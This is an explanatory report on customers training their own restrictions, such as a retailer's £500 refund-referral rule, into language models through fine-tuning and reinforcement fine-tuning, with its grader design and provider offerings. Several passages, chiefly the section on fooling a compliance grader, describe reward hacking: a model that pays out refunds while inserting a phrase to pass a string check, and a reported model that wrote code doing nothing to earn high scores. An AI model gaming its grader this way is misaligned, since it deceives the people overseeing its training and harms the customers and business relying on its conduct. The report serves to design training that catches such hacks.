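# Customer-run reinforcement fine-tuning and custom models: can buyers train their own restrictions into AI systems?

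## What it means to put a buyer's restriction into a model's weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, called weights. The developer sets these weights through training, and a business that pays for access normally uses the model as it comes. In recent years, developers such as OpenAI and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft have sold services that let customers train a model further on their own material, producing a version with different weights from everyone else's. The vendors call this fine-tuning, custom models or customisation, and market it mainly as a way to make a model better at a job. A cautious company might instead want to use it to stop a model from doing certain things.

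A retailer might put a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a language model connected to the retailer's software, so it can look up orders and issue refunds as well as chat. The retailer's one firm rule is that every refund above £500 goes to a member of staff. The agent may refund an £80 kettle by itself, but it must hand over a request for £620 back on a television, however persuasive or angry the customer is.

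### Weights, and how a customer changes them

A model takes in text as numbers, transforms them through many layers using its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A rule is "in the weights" if those probabilities lead to the right behaviour, so that a £620 request makes the model far more likely to hand over than to pay. The rule is a tendency that training has produced from cases, so nobody can open the model and find a line about £500. It has no sharp cutoff at £500 unless the cases happened to teach one.

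A customer's training starts from a base model and produces a custom variant. The base model does not change, and other customers continue to use it. The frontier training run comes earlier, when a developer trains its own most capable general model. Most customers have no part in that run, though some have bought deeper changes than ordinary fine-tuning allows. In *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), OpenAI offered selected organisations a custom GPT-4, with its own researchers modifying every step of training, and warned that the programme would be very limited and expensive.

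Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the oldest and simplest of the methods on sale. The retailer writes hundreds of example conversations, each with the reply it wants, and training adjusts the weights to make each fragment of those replies more probable. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes the material as "fixed input-response pairs". The model learns to imitate the examples, and if they include a £620 television and a £900 sofa, the retailer hopes it will treat a £700 bicycle the same way.

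Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. The usual technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while limiting how far the tuned model drifts from the base model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added DPO to its service on 17 December 2024. The format is appealing for restrictions because the worse answer can be an example of the breach, such as the agent paying out £620.

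Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model by scoring its answers, so it needs no example answers to copy. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a repeated cycle. The platform takes a request from the customer's dataset and has the model produce several answers. A grader, which is a program or another model, gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The platform then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next request. Suppose the agent answers the £620 request eight times, handing over in six cases (reward 1) and paying in two (reward 0). In the common form of the method, the update compares each reward with the average, here 0.75, so handing over becomes more likely and paying less likely. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*,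 the customer has to supply training data, validation data to test for overfitting (learning the training cases too closely to cope with new ones), and the definition of the grader.

McKay writes in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that SFT teaches a model to mimic, while RFT "teaches a model how to think through problems". That description is generous to RFT. OpenAI's plainer account, that RFT makes high-scoring outputs more likely, is safer to rely on. The written rule affects the weights only through the grader's scores. If every training case were above £500, an agent that handed over every purchase, including those below £500, would earn full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without the conduct that the reward was meant to measure.

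Adapters determine which numbers training changes, which is a separate choice from the training method. The provider can freeze a model's weights and train a small set of added ones. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a large table of weights W stays fixed while training sets the numbers in two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are each eight numbers wide on their short side, they hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Nova Forge SDK*, a republished AWS post, lists both LoRA and full training among the options for Amazon's Nova models, alongside SFT, DPO and RFT. A rule trained into an adapter is still in the weights, because the added numbers are used to calculate every answer. But the rule is easy to remove, because unloading the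 adapter restores the base model.

### Three places for the £500 rule

The easiest place to put a restriction is in the instructions that the retailer's software sends with each request. A single sentence is enough, such as "Refer every refund above £500 to a member of staff." The model's weights stay the same as for the AI company's other customers, and the retailer can quickly change the figure to £400. But the model receives both the instruction and the shopper's pleas as text, and it has to give the instruction priority every time.

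The retailer can also put the rule in software around the model. To move money, an agent produces a request (a "tool call") that other software carries out, and the retailer can add a check before that happens. In AWS's version, described by InfoQ (2026), a policy engine accepts or rejects the tool calls the model proposes, and the model has no part in the enforcement. Any restriction enforced this way, whether by a filter, a permission or an approval step, is an outside control.

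AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* illustrates this with an example close to the retailer's. An administrator types that the user "refund-agent" may process refunds when the amount is less than $500. The service translates the sentence into Cedar, a language for permissions, with a condition that the amount be below 500. Cedar denies anything that no policy permits, so unless another policy allows it, a $620 refund fails even if the customer has gotten the model to attempt it.

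The translation still takes some care. AWS's condition stops a refund of exactly 500, which the retailer's rule would allow. Cedar also evaluates one request at a time, as InfoQ points out, so two refunds of £310 on the same television would both pass. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a second policy language, Dogwood, addresses this with rules that, within one session, can keep a running total or require an approval before a transfer. The refund rule also checks only tool calls, so it would miss an agent that writes "your £620 is on its way" without calling a tool. The retailer would need another control on the outgoing text to catch that promise.

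The retailer's remaining option is to put the rule in the weights. It trains a custom variant that tends to hand off large refund cases whether or not the request includes an instruction about them, and (if the training went well) tends not to promise those refunds either. This report calls a rule meant to hold in this way a trained restriction. There is some evidence that material can move from the instructions into the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that the hiring site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the length of its prompts by 80%. However, Indeed wanted lower cost and faster replies, and its model was explaining job recommendations to job seekers, with nobody pressing it to break a rule.

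A retailer could put the restriction in all three places at once, and probably should if the sums are large.

### Three things that vendors call customisation

A buyer looking for a trained restriction will find sales pages that seem to offer one. Techzine's *OpenAI opens the door to reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini* lists products, processes, terminology and safety standards together as things a company can tailor a model to, although these are quite different purchases.

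Most of the published results are about improving task performance. OpenAI reports that a GPT-4 fine-tuned for the operator SK Telecom improved by 35% at summarising customer conversations and by 33% at recognising what callers wanted. For Harvey, a legal software company, OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of case law and related material, and lawyers preferred the result to GPT-4 in 97% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Dev Digest* reports that RFT improved the software company Accordance's results on tax and accounting work by 40%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) claims average accuracy gains of 66% over base models, and *Frontier Tuning* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own personnel department raised successful task completion from 13% to 87%. These are all vendors' figures, and none measures whether a model refrained from doing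 something.

Buyers can also train a model to apply their rules to other people's material. A moderation model marks users' posts that break the site's rules, and a contract-review model flags suppliers' clauses that depart from company policy. Although the training data is full of rules, this training doesn't restrict what the model itself does. A model that flags every improper refund in the logs of human staff could still pay out an improper £620 refund if someone connected it to the till.

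The retailer wants to limit the model's own conduct. From here on, "restriction" means only a rule that does this.

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* contains all of these. AWS describes a service for building custom models from early stages of Nova, promises better accuracy on specific tasks, suggests that media companies train models to understand their moderation requirements, and mentions a toolkit for configuring the model's safety and content settings. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) refers to "custom safety guardrails" built with the same toolkit. These safety settings come closest to a restriction, although settings for sensitive content are quite different from a rule about refunds.

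These distinctions are not always clear. OpenAI's worked example of RFT uses the security policy of a fictional company called Copernicus. The model receives questions such as whether the company has a dedicated security team, and it must reply "yes", "no" or "needs review" with a short explanation. The policy is the subject of the questions and places no duty on the model. Still, the correct reply is "needs review" where the policy is silent, for instance on encryption in transit, and the grader marks down an answer that assumes too much. A model trained to withhold a "yes" it cannot support has learned something similar to passing a refund request to a colleague.

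Developers already train limits into weights. In December 2024 OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, a strategy for teaching its safety specifications directly to its reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). Earlier in the same series of announcements, it had presented RFT to customers and described it as most useful for tasks that have a "correct" answer and require accuracy, in fields such as law, science and finance. OpenAI thus considers the general idea sound enough to use on its own models, but it offered RFT to buyers for a different purpose, and the tool may or may not work for training in their restrictions.

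### Chronology

- August 2023: OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5.
- 6 November 2023: OpenAI launched its Custom Models programme.
- 4 April 2024: OpenAI added assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff help with the training.
- December 2024: OpenAI previewed RFT in a research programme; The Decoder gives the month.
- 7 May 2025: OpenAI released RFT for general use, on the small reasoning model o4-mini, to organisations that had verified their identity.
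- 2 December 2025: AWS made Nova Forge generally available.
- 3 December 2025: AWS added RFT to Bedrock, its service for running models, starting with Nova 2 Lite.
- 7 May 2026: OpenAI notified developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, in stages that end in January 2027.
- 2 June 2026: Microsoft announced Frontier Tuning, in private preview.

### The two open questions

To train its £500 rule into a model, the retailer would have to turn the rule into training cases and a reward, then find a provider that will train a suitable model on them. The agent would then have to hand over even when a customer pushes, and keep doing so for as long as the retailer needs it to. The retailer would also want a reason to prefer this to a line of instructions and a check on the tool call.

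The other question is whether such training affects any models beyond those of the customer who paid for it. A restriction trained into one custom model constrains one company's agent. If buyers' rules, graders or data were used in frontier training runs, cautious enterprises would be shaping the models that everyone uses. OpenAI ruled this out for its Custom Models programme at the launch in 2023, saying it would not use customers' models to train others or reuse their proprietary data elsewhere.

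## How a written rule becomes a reward

Before reinforcement fine-tuning can use the retailer's one-sentence rule about refunds above £500, the retailer has to turn it into a file of refund requests and a grader. If either contains a slight error, the model learns a slightly different rule.

OpenAI and Microsoft document almost the same procedure, and Microsoft's service trains OpenAI's o4-mini model. OpenAI is closing its service, but a buyer would still follow these steps at Microsoft and similar ones at AWS.

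### The file of cases

Each line of the training file is one case, with the conversation up to the point where the agent has to answer and any extra fields the grader needs. Microsoft (2026), in its April guidance for developers, compares this with supervised fine-tuning, where each line ends with the reply the model should imitate. In RFT, the conversation ends with the user's or developer's message, and the reference answer goes in a separate field for the grader.

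For the retailer, one line might contain a shopper's request for £800 back on a sofa, with separate fields for the amount, 800, and the correct action, "refer". The field names have to match those in the grader exactly. Microsoft warns that the job can otherwise fail silently or score answers incorrectly.

The limits on dataset size are generous for a single rule. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* sets a maximum of 20,000 prompts, and AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models* sets a minimum of 100 records. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and Microsoft recommends starting with 10 to 100.

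The mix of cases in the file matters more than the number of cases. It has to include more than a few small refunds that the agent should pay. If 90% of the cases are above £500, an agent that refers every request regardless of amount averages 0.9. Real traffic is probably skewed the other way. If only 3% of the retailer's refunds exceed £500, an agent that pays every request averages 0.97.

OpenAI's guide to scoring answers, *Graders*, recommends balancing such a dataset or giving extra weight to the rare cases. In their talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team recommend that training and test data closely resemble production traffic. The retailer can't fully do both for a rule about rare events. A reasonable compromise would be to train on a roughly even mix, then test on realistic traffic and count the breaches separately.

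Even if the examples are split evenly between large and small refunds, the agent can learn the wrong rule. If all the large refunds are for sofas and televisions and all the small ones are for kettles, it can learn to refer requests based on the product instead of the amount. The retailer needs to include examples such as a £900 camera lens and a £40 sofa cushion, along with requests at £499, £500 and £501. It also needs cases where the price of a single item differs from the refund amount, such as a refund for three £200 chairs in one order, or a £620 television whose owner only wants £50 back for a scratch.

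### What a grader can check

A string-check grader compares text and returns 1 or 0. OpenAI's version can test whether the output equals, differs from or contains the reference. This works well when the agent fills in a fixed field such as "action: refer", but badly when the agent can phrase the same thing in many ways.

Text-similarity graders score how closely the output resembles a reference text, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE that count shared words or phrases. They are a poor choice for a restriction. "I have refunded the £620" and "I have not refunded the £620" share five words, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.91 out of 1, even though only the first reports a breach.

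A model grader is a second language model that receives written instructions and returns a number. It could recognise a promise of money in almost any wording ("your £800 is on its way", "consider it sorted"). However, its scores can vary between runs, so Microsoft recommends grading with code when the customer needs consistent scores. OpenAI allows only nine of its own models as graders and suggests testing the grader before training. To do this, the customer checks that the grader ranks several answers in the same order as experts did.

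Python graders run the customer's own code, which receives the model's output and the extra fields from the case and returns a number. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the code can run for up to two minutes and use up to 2 GB of memory, but it has no network access. The retailer's code therefore can't look up a sofa's price in the order system, so the training file must already contain the correct amount.

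Some services get around this by letting the grader run on the customer's side. Microsoft is previewing an endpoint grader, which sends each answer to a server the customer chooses and receives a score back. AWS customers can write the reward as a function in Lambda, the company's service for running small programs, or give written instructions to a model that judges the answers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*.

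A combined grader (a "multigrader") merges several scores with a formula. The formula can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, and functions such as the minimum and maximum.

The refund rule probably needs a combination of graders. An agent pays by making a tool call, so the most important check is on the calls. OpenAI requires the customer to supply the available tools with each training case and to have the grader score what the model puts in its calls. For amounts above 500, a short Python grader could give 0 if the agent calls the refund tool and 1 if it calls the referral tool. For smaller amounts, the scores would be reversed. A model grader could then check the text of the reply for promises that don't appear in the tool calls.

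### From eight answers to one update

After grading the model's answers to a case, the platform applies what OpenAI calls a policy-gradient update. For each answer, the training software calculates a small change to the weights that would make that answer more likely. It then multiplies the change by the answer's advantage, a number that measures how well the answer scored compared with the others. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

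A widely used way to calculate the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula as:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of answers to the same request.

Suppose the model answers the £800 request eight times, referring it twice (reward 1) and paying it six times (reward 0). The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each referral gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each payout gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to refer the request and less likely to pay it.

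The same arithmetic discourages needless referrals of small refunds. If the agent refunds an £80 kettle seven times out of eight and needlessly refers it once, the mean reward is 0.875. Each refund then gets +0.38, and the referral gets −2.65.

One group of eight answers changes the model only a little. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of each fragment of text, so the shift builds up over many cases.

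These figures are illustrative. OpenAI documents policy-gradient updates but gives no formula for the advantage, and Microsoft describes only a reward-based process. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names GRPO as its algorithm, but GRPO has several versions. According to Liu and colleagues, some recent work drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages for the sofa +0.75 and −0.25. Their own example calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of answers, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. The direction of the update is the same in each case.

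If all eight answers receive the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, explains that zero advantages produce zero gradient, so the case contributes nothing to the update.

This is a problem for restrictions, because a buyer wants breaches to be extremely rare. Suppose the agent now refers large refunds 99% of the time. The chance that all eight answers in a group refer is 0.99 to the power of 8, or about 92%, so only about one group in thirteen contains a breach to learn from. That breach gets a strong negative advantage, as the lone kettle referral did. But most of the computing now goes into groups from which the agent learns nothing, and this gets worse as the agent improves. *DAPO* proposes discarding the cases where every answer scored the same and continuing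 to sample. A retailer could get part of the same effect by writing harder cases, with more persuasive or more confusing customers.

### Choosing a checkpoint

At intervals, the platform also runs the model on the validation data and reports the average reward. OpenAI saves a checkpoint (a usable copy of the model at that point) each time and keeps the three with the highest validation averages. The customer can pause the job, test a checkpoint and resume. Microsoft's service automatically pauses the job once it has cost $5,000.

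Ranking checkpoints by average reward can select the wrong one for a restriction. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 requests, 30 of them above £500. Checkpoint A pays out on six of those 30 and gets everything else right, so it averages 0.994. Checkpoint B refers all 30 but also refers ten small refunds unnecessarily, so it averages 0.990. The platform would rank A higher, even though A breaks the rule in a fifth of the cases it covers. OpenAI also reports a separate average for each part of a combined grader, but those averages would still mix large and small refunds, so the retailer would have to look at the large refunds separately.

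### Adding scores or multiplying them

The retailer also wants the agent to be pleasant and useful, so it will want to reward helpfulness as well as compliance. The obvious formula weights them equally: 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × helpful. OpenAI's worked example of RFT, a security questionnaire for a fictional company, combines its two graders this way.

The problem for a restriction is that an agent can break it by paying out £800 and still receive a reward of 0.5. Multiplying the compliance and helpfulness scores would reduce that reward to 0.

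OpenAI multiplied scores in its own safety training for GPT-5, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. One model scores each answer's safety between 0 and 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product. A serious violation therefore earns nothing however useful it is, and a safe but useless answer earns little. The formula in OpenAI's customer guide serves a different purpose, since both graders in its questionnaire measure the quality of an answer and neither enforces a prohibition. It would be the wrong formula for a buyer to use for a restriction.

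The difference is clearest when every sampled answer breaks the rule. Suppose all eight answers pay out the £800, four warmly (helpful = 1) and four brusquely (helpful = 0.4). With addition, the warm answers get a reward of 0.5 and the brusque ones get 0.2. The warm answers therefore have a positive advantage and become more likely, which teaches the agent to break the rule more politely. With multiplication, all eight get 0 and the update has no effect.

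Multiplication also has a weakness when some answers comply. The last column below shows a third formula that the retailer could write with the operators OpenAI permits.

| Answer to the £800 request | Compliant | Helpful | 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × helpful | Compliant × helpful | Compliant × (0.5 + 0.5 × helpful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers it and explains what happens next | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
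| Refers it in one curt line | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Pays it warmly | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With plain multiplication, a curt referral scores almost as low as a breach. In a group of six good referrals, one curt one and one payout, both plain addition and plain multiplication discourage the payout only about 1.2 times as strongly as the curt referral, while the third formula discourages it about 3.4 times as strongly. The third formula seems closer to what a retailer wants, since a curt referral loses some goodwill and the payout costs £800.

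The third formula rewards helpfulness only when the answer complies. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of reward when one goal matters more than another. They found that a model often concentrates on the easier goal, even if the harder one has a larger weight, and that making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. They tested this on mathematics with a length limit, so it is only indirect evidence about refunds. But the situation is similar, because being nice to a shopper is easier for a language model than turning down an angry one.

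Whatever the formula, the helpfulness grader has to give credit for helpful referrals. If it scores only whether shoppers got what they asked for, every correct referral gets 0 for helpfulness, and under plain multiplication every answer to the £800 request gets a reward of 0. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues also gave credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a constructive alternative. For the retailer, that could mean telling the shopper who will call and when.

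### Which rules suit the method

OpenAI's published conditions for using RFT rule out many of the things a cautious company might want to train.

Under OpenAI's test, conscientious experts working separately with the same information as the model must reach the same conclusion. The £500 rule passes easily, but "Be cautious with refunds" fails because one manager would refund £480 to a customer who has returned five items this month and another would refer the request.

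The retailer could ask a model grader to score caution from 0 to 1, and the job would run, but it would train the model on whatever the grader associates with the word "caution". OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the task or splitting it into clearer parts until experts agree. The retailer might end up with three rules: refer anything above £500, anything without proof of purchase and anything from an account less than 30 days old. The model can be trained on these rules, but they leave out the general disposition to be careful. The retailer can only hope that the model learns some of that too and applies it in situations the rules don't mention.

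Vendors disagree about how well RFT suits subjective goals. OpenAI lists style and safety among the things RFT can tune. AWS includes creative writing and content moderation, with a model as the judge. Microsoft tells customers not to use RFT for style or tone, and Zi and Hang warn against tasks where success is a matter of taste. A buyer who wants to train restrictions into a model should probably follow the stricter advice, because a restriction that two managers would interpret differently is also hard to audit.

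The model also has to succeed some of the time already, because if the agent never refers a large refund, there is nothing to reinforce. AWS advises using supervised fine-tuning first if rewards are consistently 0%, and says that RFT may be unnecessary if they are already above 95%. A restriction could easily be above 95% before training, since a base model with the £500 rule in its instructions may already refer nearly every straightforward request. RFT would then have little to improve except the difficult cases.

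Guessing must not earn a high reward, but the £500 rule allows only two actions, so an agent that chooses at random is right half the time. An agent can also be right for a bad reason, such as referring every customer who sounds angry. OpenAI suggests, among other things, adding more categories and asking for a short written answer. The retailer could add other correct actions, such as asking for an order number or declining a return that is too late. It could also require the agent to state the refund amount and grade that too. Pairs of cases that differ only in the amount would also help, because an agent that reacts to tone would get one of each pair wrong.

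OpenAI also recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, which is difficult to apply to prohibitions because a rule such as a refund limit is naturally pass or fail. Yuan and colleagues handled this by grading violations by severity and giving borderline answers intermediate safety scores. The retailer could similarly give 0 for paying £800, 0.2 for promising it without paying, and 1 for a clean referral. The agent could then learn from differences in score even when clean referrals are rare. But in a group with six payouts and two promises, the promises would get the positive advantage, so the agent would at first learn to make promises. It might not improve beyond that if clean referrals never appeared.

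The best candidates are narrow rules with a correct action that software can identify, such as referring refunds above a limit or requiring an identity check before changing an address. OpenAI lists applying complex rules correctly as one of three main uses for RFT, and Microsoft recommends the method for enforcing policies that a grader can check. Some of OpenAI's examples involve judging documents or other people's posts, so they don't show whether the method works equally well for restraining an agent's own actions.

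### Rules about long sequences of actions

A refund agent usually takes several steps. It looks up an order, reads the returns policy, asks the customer a question and perhaps makes several payments. A grader that scored each payment separately would miss the two £310 refunds on one television.

Ordinary RFT can score the tool calls that a model writes, but according to Zi and Hang it isn't enough for training an agent, which also has to see the results its tools return. They describe an extension called Agent RFT, in which the model calls the customer's tools during training. The platform gives each attempt at a task its own identifier and attaches it to every tool call and to the final answer. The customer's system can use the identifier to record the whole attempt and grade it at the end. The retailer could then use a grader that adds up the payments on each order and gives 0 if the total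 exceeds £500 without a referral.

Most retailers wouldn't want a model in training to issue real refunds, so they would need imitation tools. Hang says customers do build these, and that they work reasonably well for teaching a model to write better tool calls. They work less well when the model has to reason about realistic results, as when it searches a large collection of documents. A fake payment tool that replies "done" should be easy to make, but a realistic returns history for thousands of invented customers would take more effort.

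Long sequences also make it harder to learn which action caused the result. Under the basic GRPO formula, one advantage applies to every fragment of text in an attempt. If an agent does 30 sensible things and then pays £800, the update discourages all 31 steps equally. Training can separate the bad step from the good ones only across many attempts, because the sensible steps also appear in attempts that score well. Zi and Hang call this problem credit assignment and consider it central to training agents. A rule that is broken by one identifiable action will therefore probably be easier to train than one that is broken gradually by many small actions.

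Good design of the tools and the grader can avoid some of that difficulty. Microsoft recommends giving marks for necessary intermediate steps, such as looking something up before changing it. It also says an agent needs the right tools to learn when to escalate. In its example, an agent that escalates problems to people should also have a tool for checking whether the recipient is available.

Hang gives one example that is close to a restriction on a sequence of actions. The trainers set a maximum number of tool calls, cut off any attempt that exceeds it and apply a penalty. He says the model learns to stay within the limit while performing as well as before or better. This is encouraging for buyers because the limit governs the model's own conduct across a whole task. But its purpose was efficiency, and no customer was trying to persuade the model to exceed it.

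Some rules can't be captured by a reward for a single attempt because they apply across many attempts. For example, a retailer might limit each household to three goodwill refunds per year. Each conversation may look acceptable, with the breach visible only in the retailer's records. The retailer could have a tool return the number of refunds so far and train the agent to stop at three, but the count would still come from the records, and the agent would learn only to act on it.

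### Fooling a compliance grader

Reward hacking is easy to produce by accident. Suppose the retailer tests compliance on large refunds with only a string check, which gives a reply 1 if it contains the words "member of staff" and 0 otherwise. A model grader scores helpfulness, and the reward is compliant × helpful.

Of eight answers to the £800 request, five pay the money without mentioning staff, so they score 0. Two make a proper referral and score 0.9 each. The eighth pays the full £800 and adds, "Every member of staff here wishes you a lovely weekend!" It passes the string check, and the helpfulness grader gives it 1 because the shopper gets the money immediately. Its total reward is 1.0, the highest in the group. The GRPO formula gives each proper referral an advantage of +1.21 and the payout with the friendly message +1.44.

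The model can learn this without intending to trick the grader. The phrase appeared in one of its samples, the grader scored that sample highly, and the update made the phrase more likely. After enough updates, the agent may pay every large refund and tell the customer that the staff send their best wishes.

The training charts may not reveal the problem. Microsoft tells customers to watch for training and validation rewards moving apart, as a sign of possible reward hacking. But the same grader scores both sets, so a trick that also works on new cases will raise both averages together, and the retailer would see what looks like steady improvement. OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts.

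Someone therefore has to read the answers. Zi describes a company called Mako that was training a model to write fast code for graphics chips. The model learned to score well without doing the work, sometimes by writing code that did nothing. Mako's staff read the attempts and found seven hacks. They tightened the model grader's criteria to catch all seven and added a program that analysed the code's structure to check that it was real.

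The retailer's equivalent is to grade the refund tool call instead of the phrase. An answer that pays £800 then earns 0, whatever its wording. The grader also needs to check that the referral call contains the right order and amount, since Microsoft cites incorrect tool calls that still pass a pattern check as an example of reward hacking. An agent that calls the referral tool but records an £800 sofa refund as a £0 query would leave the customer without a refund.

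## What the services let a customer change, and what the provider keeps

The retailer has a file of refund cases and a grader, but it still needs a company that will train a model with them. Providers differ mainly in how early in a model's training a customer can start customizing it, and in what they check before the customized model can be deployed. This comparison covers OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not what Google, Anthropic or Mistral currently offer.

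| Service | Who can get it | Training starts from | Who sets the reward | Where the variant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RFT | Existing fine-tuning customers | A finished model | The customer, using OpenAI's grader types | OpenAI's API |
| Amazon Bedrock RFT | AWS customers | A finished model | The customer, as code or as instructions to a judge model | Bedrock |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Subscribers Amazon approves | A finished or partly trained Nova model | The customer, in its own systems if it likes | Bedrock or SageMaker |
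| Microsoft Foundry fine-tuning | Microsoft customers | A finished model | The customer, using Microsoft's grader types or (in preview) its own server | Microsoft's servers |
| Microsoft Frontier Tuning | Customers in a private preview | Existing models | The customer and Microsoft's engineers together | Inside the customer's "compliance boundary" |

### The stage at which training begins

Developers build a large model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of general text. Mid-training continues with smaller amounts of more specialised material. In post-training, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model how to behave. Most customer training, including RFT at OpenAI and on Bedrock, comes after all three stages.

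Nova Forge also lets subscribers start from earlier versions of Nova, using checkpoints from the end of pre-training, mid-training or post-training. Amazon employees Mark Andrews and Karan Bhandarkar explained in a conference talk (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that the reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The rate climbs at the start of training, stays high for most of it and falls towards the end. A customer who starts after the rate has fallen has to teach new material to a model that has largely finished learning.

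Training a model on new material can also damage abilities it already had, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Forge lets customers mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected, so that the model keeps training on its old skills while it learns new ones. AWS claims that this preserves safety benefits as well as reasoning and the ability to follow instructions.

The right starting point depends on how much data the customer has. Bhandarkar recommends the pre-trained checkpoint for vast amounts of proprietary text and the mid-trained one for intermediate amounts. Companies that have example answers, or that want to do reinforcement learning, can start from the post-trained model. The retailer, with a few hundred cases for its refund rule, belongs in the last group, so it would start about where Bedrock RFT does. Forge's early checkpoints are for teaching a model a subject.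 Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) reported that Amazon was offering companies models with more industry-specific knowledge.

Mid-training a bank's model on thousands of compliance manuals might make it more cautious, but a model can learn a lot about compliance rules without learning to follow them.

Starting from an early checkpoint could even make a cautious buyer's job harder. Amazon trains Nova's own safeguards in during post-training, according to AWS's *Teaching models to forget*, so a customer who starts from the pre-trained checkpoint presumably gets a model without most of them and has to put them back. That would explain why Forge comes with a "responsible AI toolkit". AWS advertised custom safety guardrails with the toolkit, but in the user guide it describes the toolkit more specifically, as a way to align a model with Amazon's own responsible-AI guidelines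 during training and to moderate its answers once it is running. The retailer would have to add its £500 rule through ordinary training, with a reward it writes itself.

### Who runs the scoring

Bedrock RFT requires the least preparation by the customer. The retailer can train on stored logs of its agent's past conversations without preparing a separate file, and AWS supplies seven reward templates to adapt. The logs would contain real customers' wording, which is hard to invent, but the retailer would still have to add examples involving large refunds.

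Forge gives the customer far more control. Its subscribers can run whole conversations in their own systems, which AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* calls "Bring Your Own Orchestration". This option is meant for tasks with several turns and for rewards that take more than 15 minutes to calculate.

In the example of the two £310 refunds for one television, Amazon's training system sends a request for an attempt to the part of the cloud that the retailer controls, where a small program puts it in a queue. The retailer's software retrieves the request and simulates the customer, getting each reply from the model and passing any tool calls to a mock refund system. A database keeps the running total of payments. The retailer's reward function then scores the attempt 0 because the payments total £620 and there was no referral. The software returns the attempt and its score, and Amazon's trainer updates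 the weights.

So the retailer can control everything that goes into the reward, while Amazon keeps control of the step that changes the model's weights. AWS treats the detailed instructions as confidential and gives them only to subscribers, so a buyer can't study the whole arrangement before signing up.

Microsoft's Frontier Tuning does more of the work for the customer. The customer supplies its documents, workflows and conventions, and the model trains in a managed environment with virtual copies of the customer's tools, so it can practise issuing refunds without moving any money. During the private preview, Microsoft provides engineers who can help define the task, set the evaluation criteria and run the training. A retailer could presumably ask them to make correct referrals one of the criteria, but it would want to see exactly how they combine that score with one for helpfulness.

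### Who holds the weights

After training, a Nova variant's files go into storage that Amazon manages. Bedrock validates and imports them from there, as AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* explains. Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, describes a Forge model as a private artifact that stays within the customer's AWS account. The retailer would have sole use of its variant but could run it only on Amazon's machines.

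Amazon has since added a second place to run these models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* describes a service that gives customers more control over the hardware and over how capacity grows with demand. The retailer can use SageMaker if it trained the whole model or merged its adapter into the model, but AWS sends unmerged adapters to Bedrock. Merging means calculating W + BA once and storing the result as the new W, so the rule no longer sits in a separate file that someone could unload.

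That protection is modest, because the retailer's software still sets which model to call. An OpenAI variant has its own ID, and a Nova variant has its own Amazon resource name. If a programmer replaces that identifier with the base model's, perhaps to save money or while debugging, the agent loses the £500 rule but otherwise chats as before.

Microsoft hosts Foundry models entirely on its own servers. It says the models have no connection to their original developers while running, so a retailer using a variant of OpenAI's o4-mini there would not send its customers' conversations to OpenAI.

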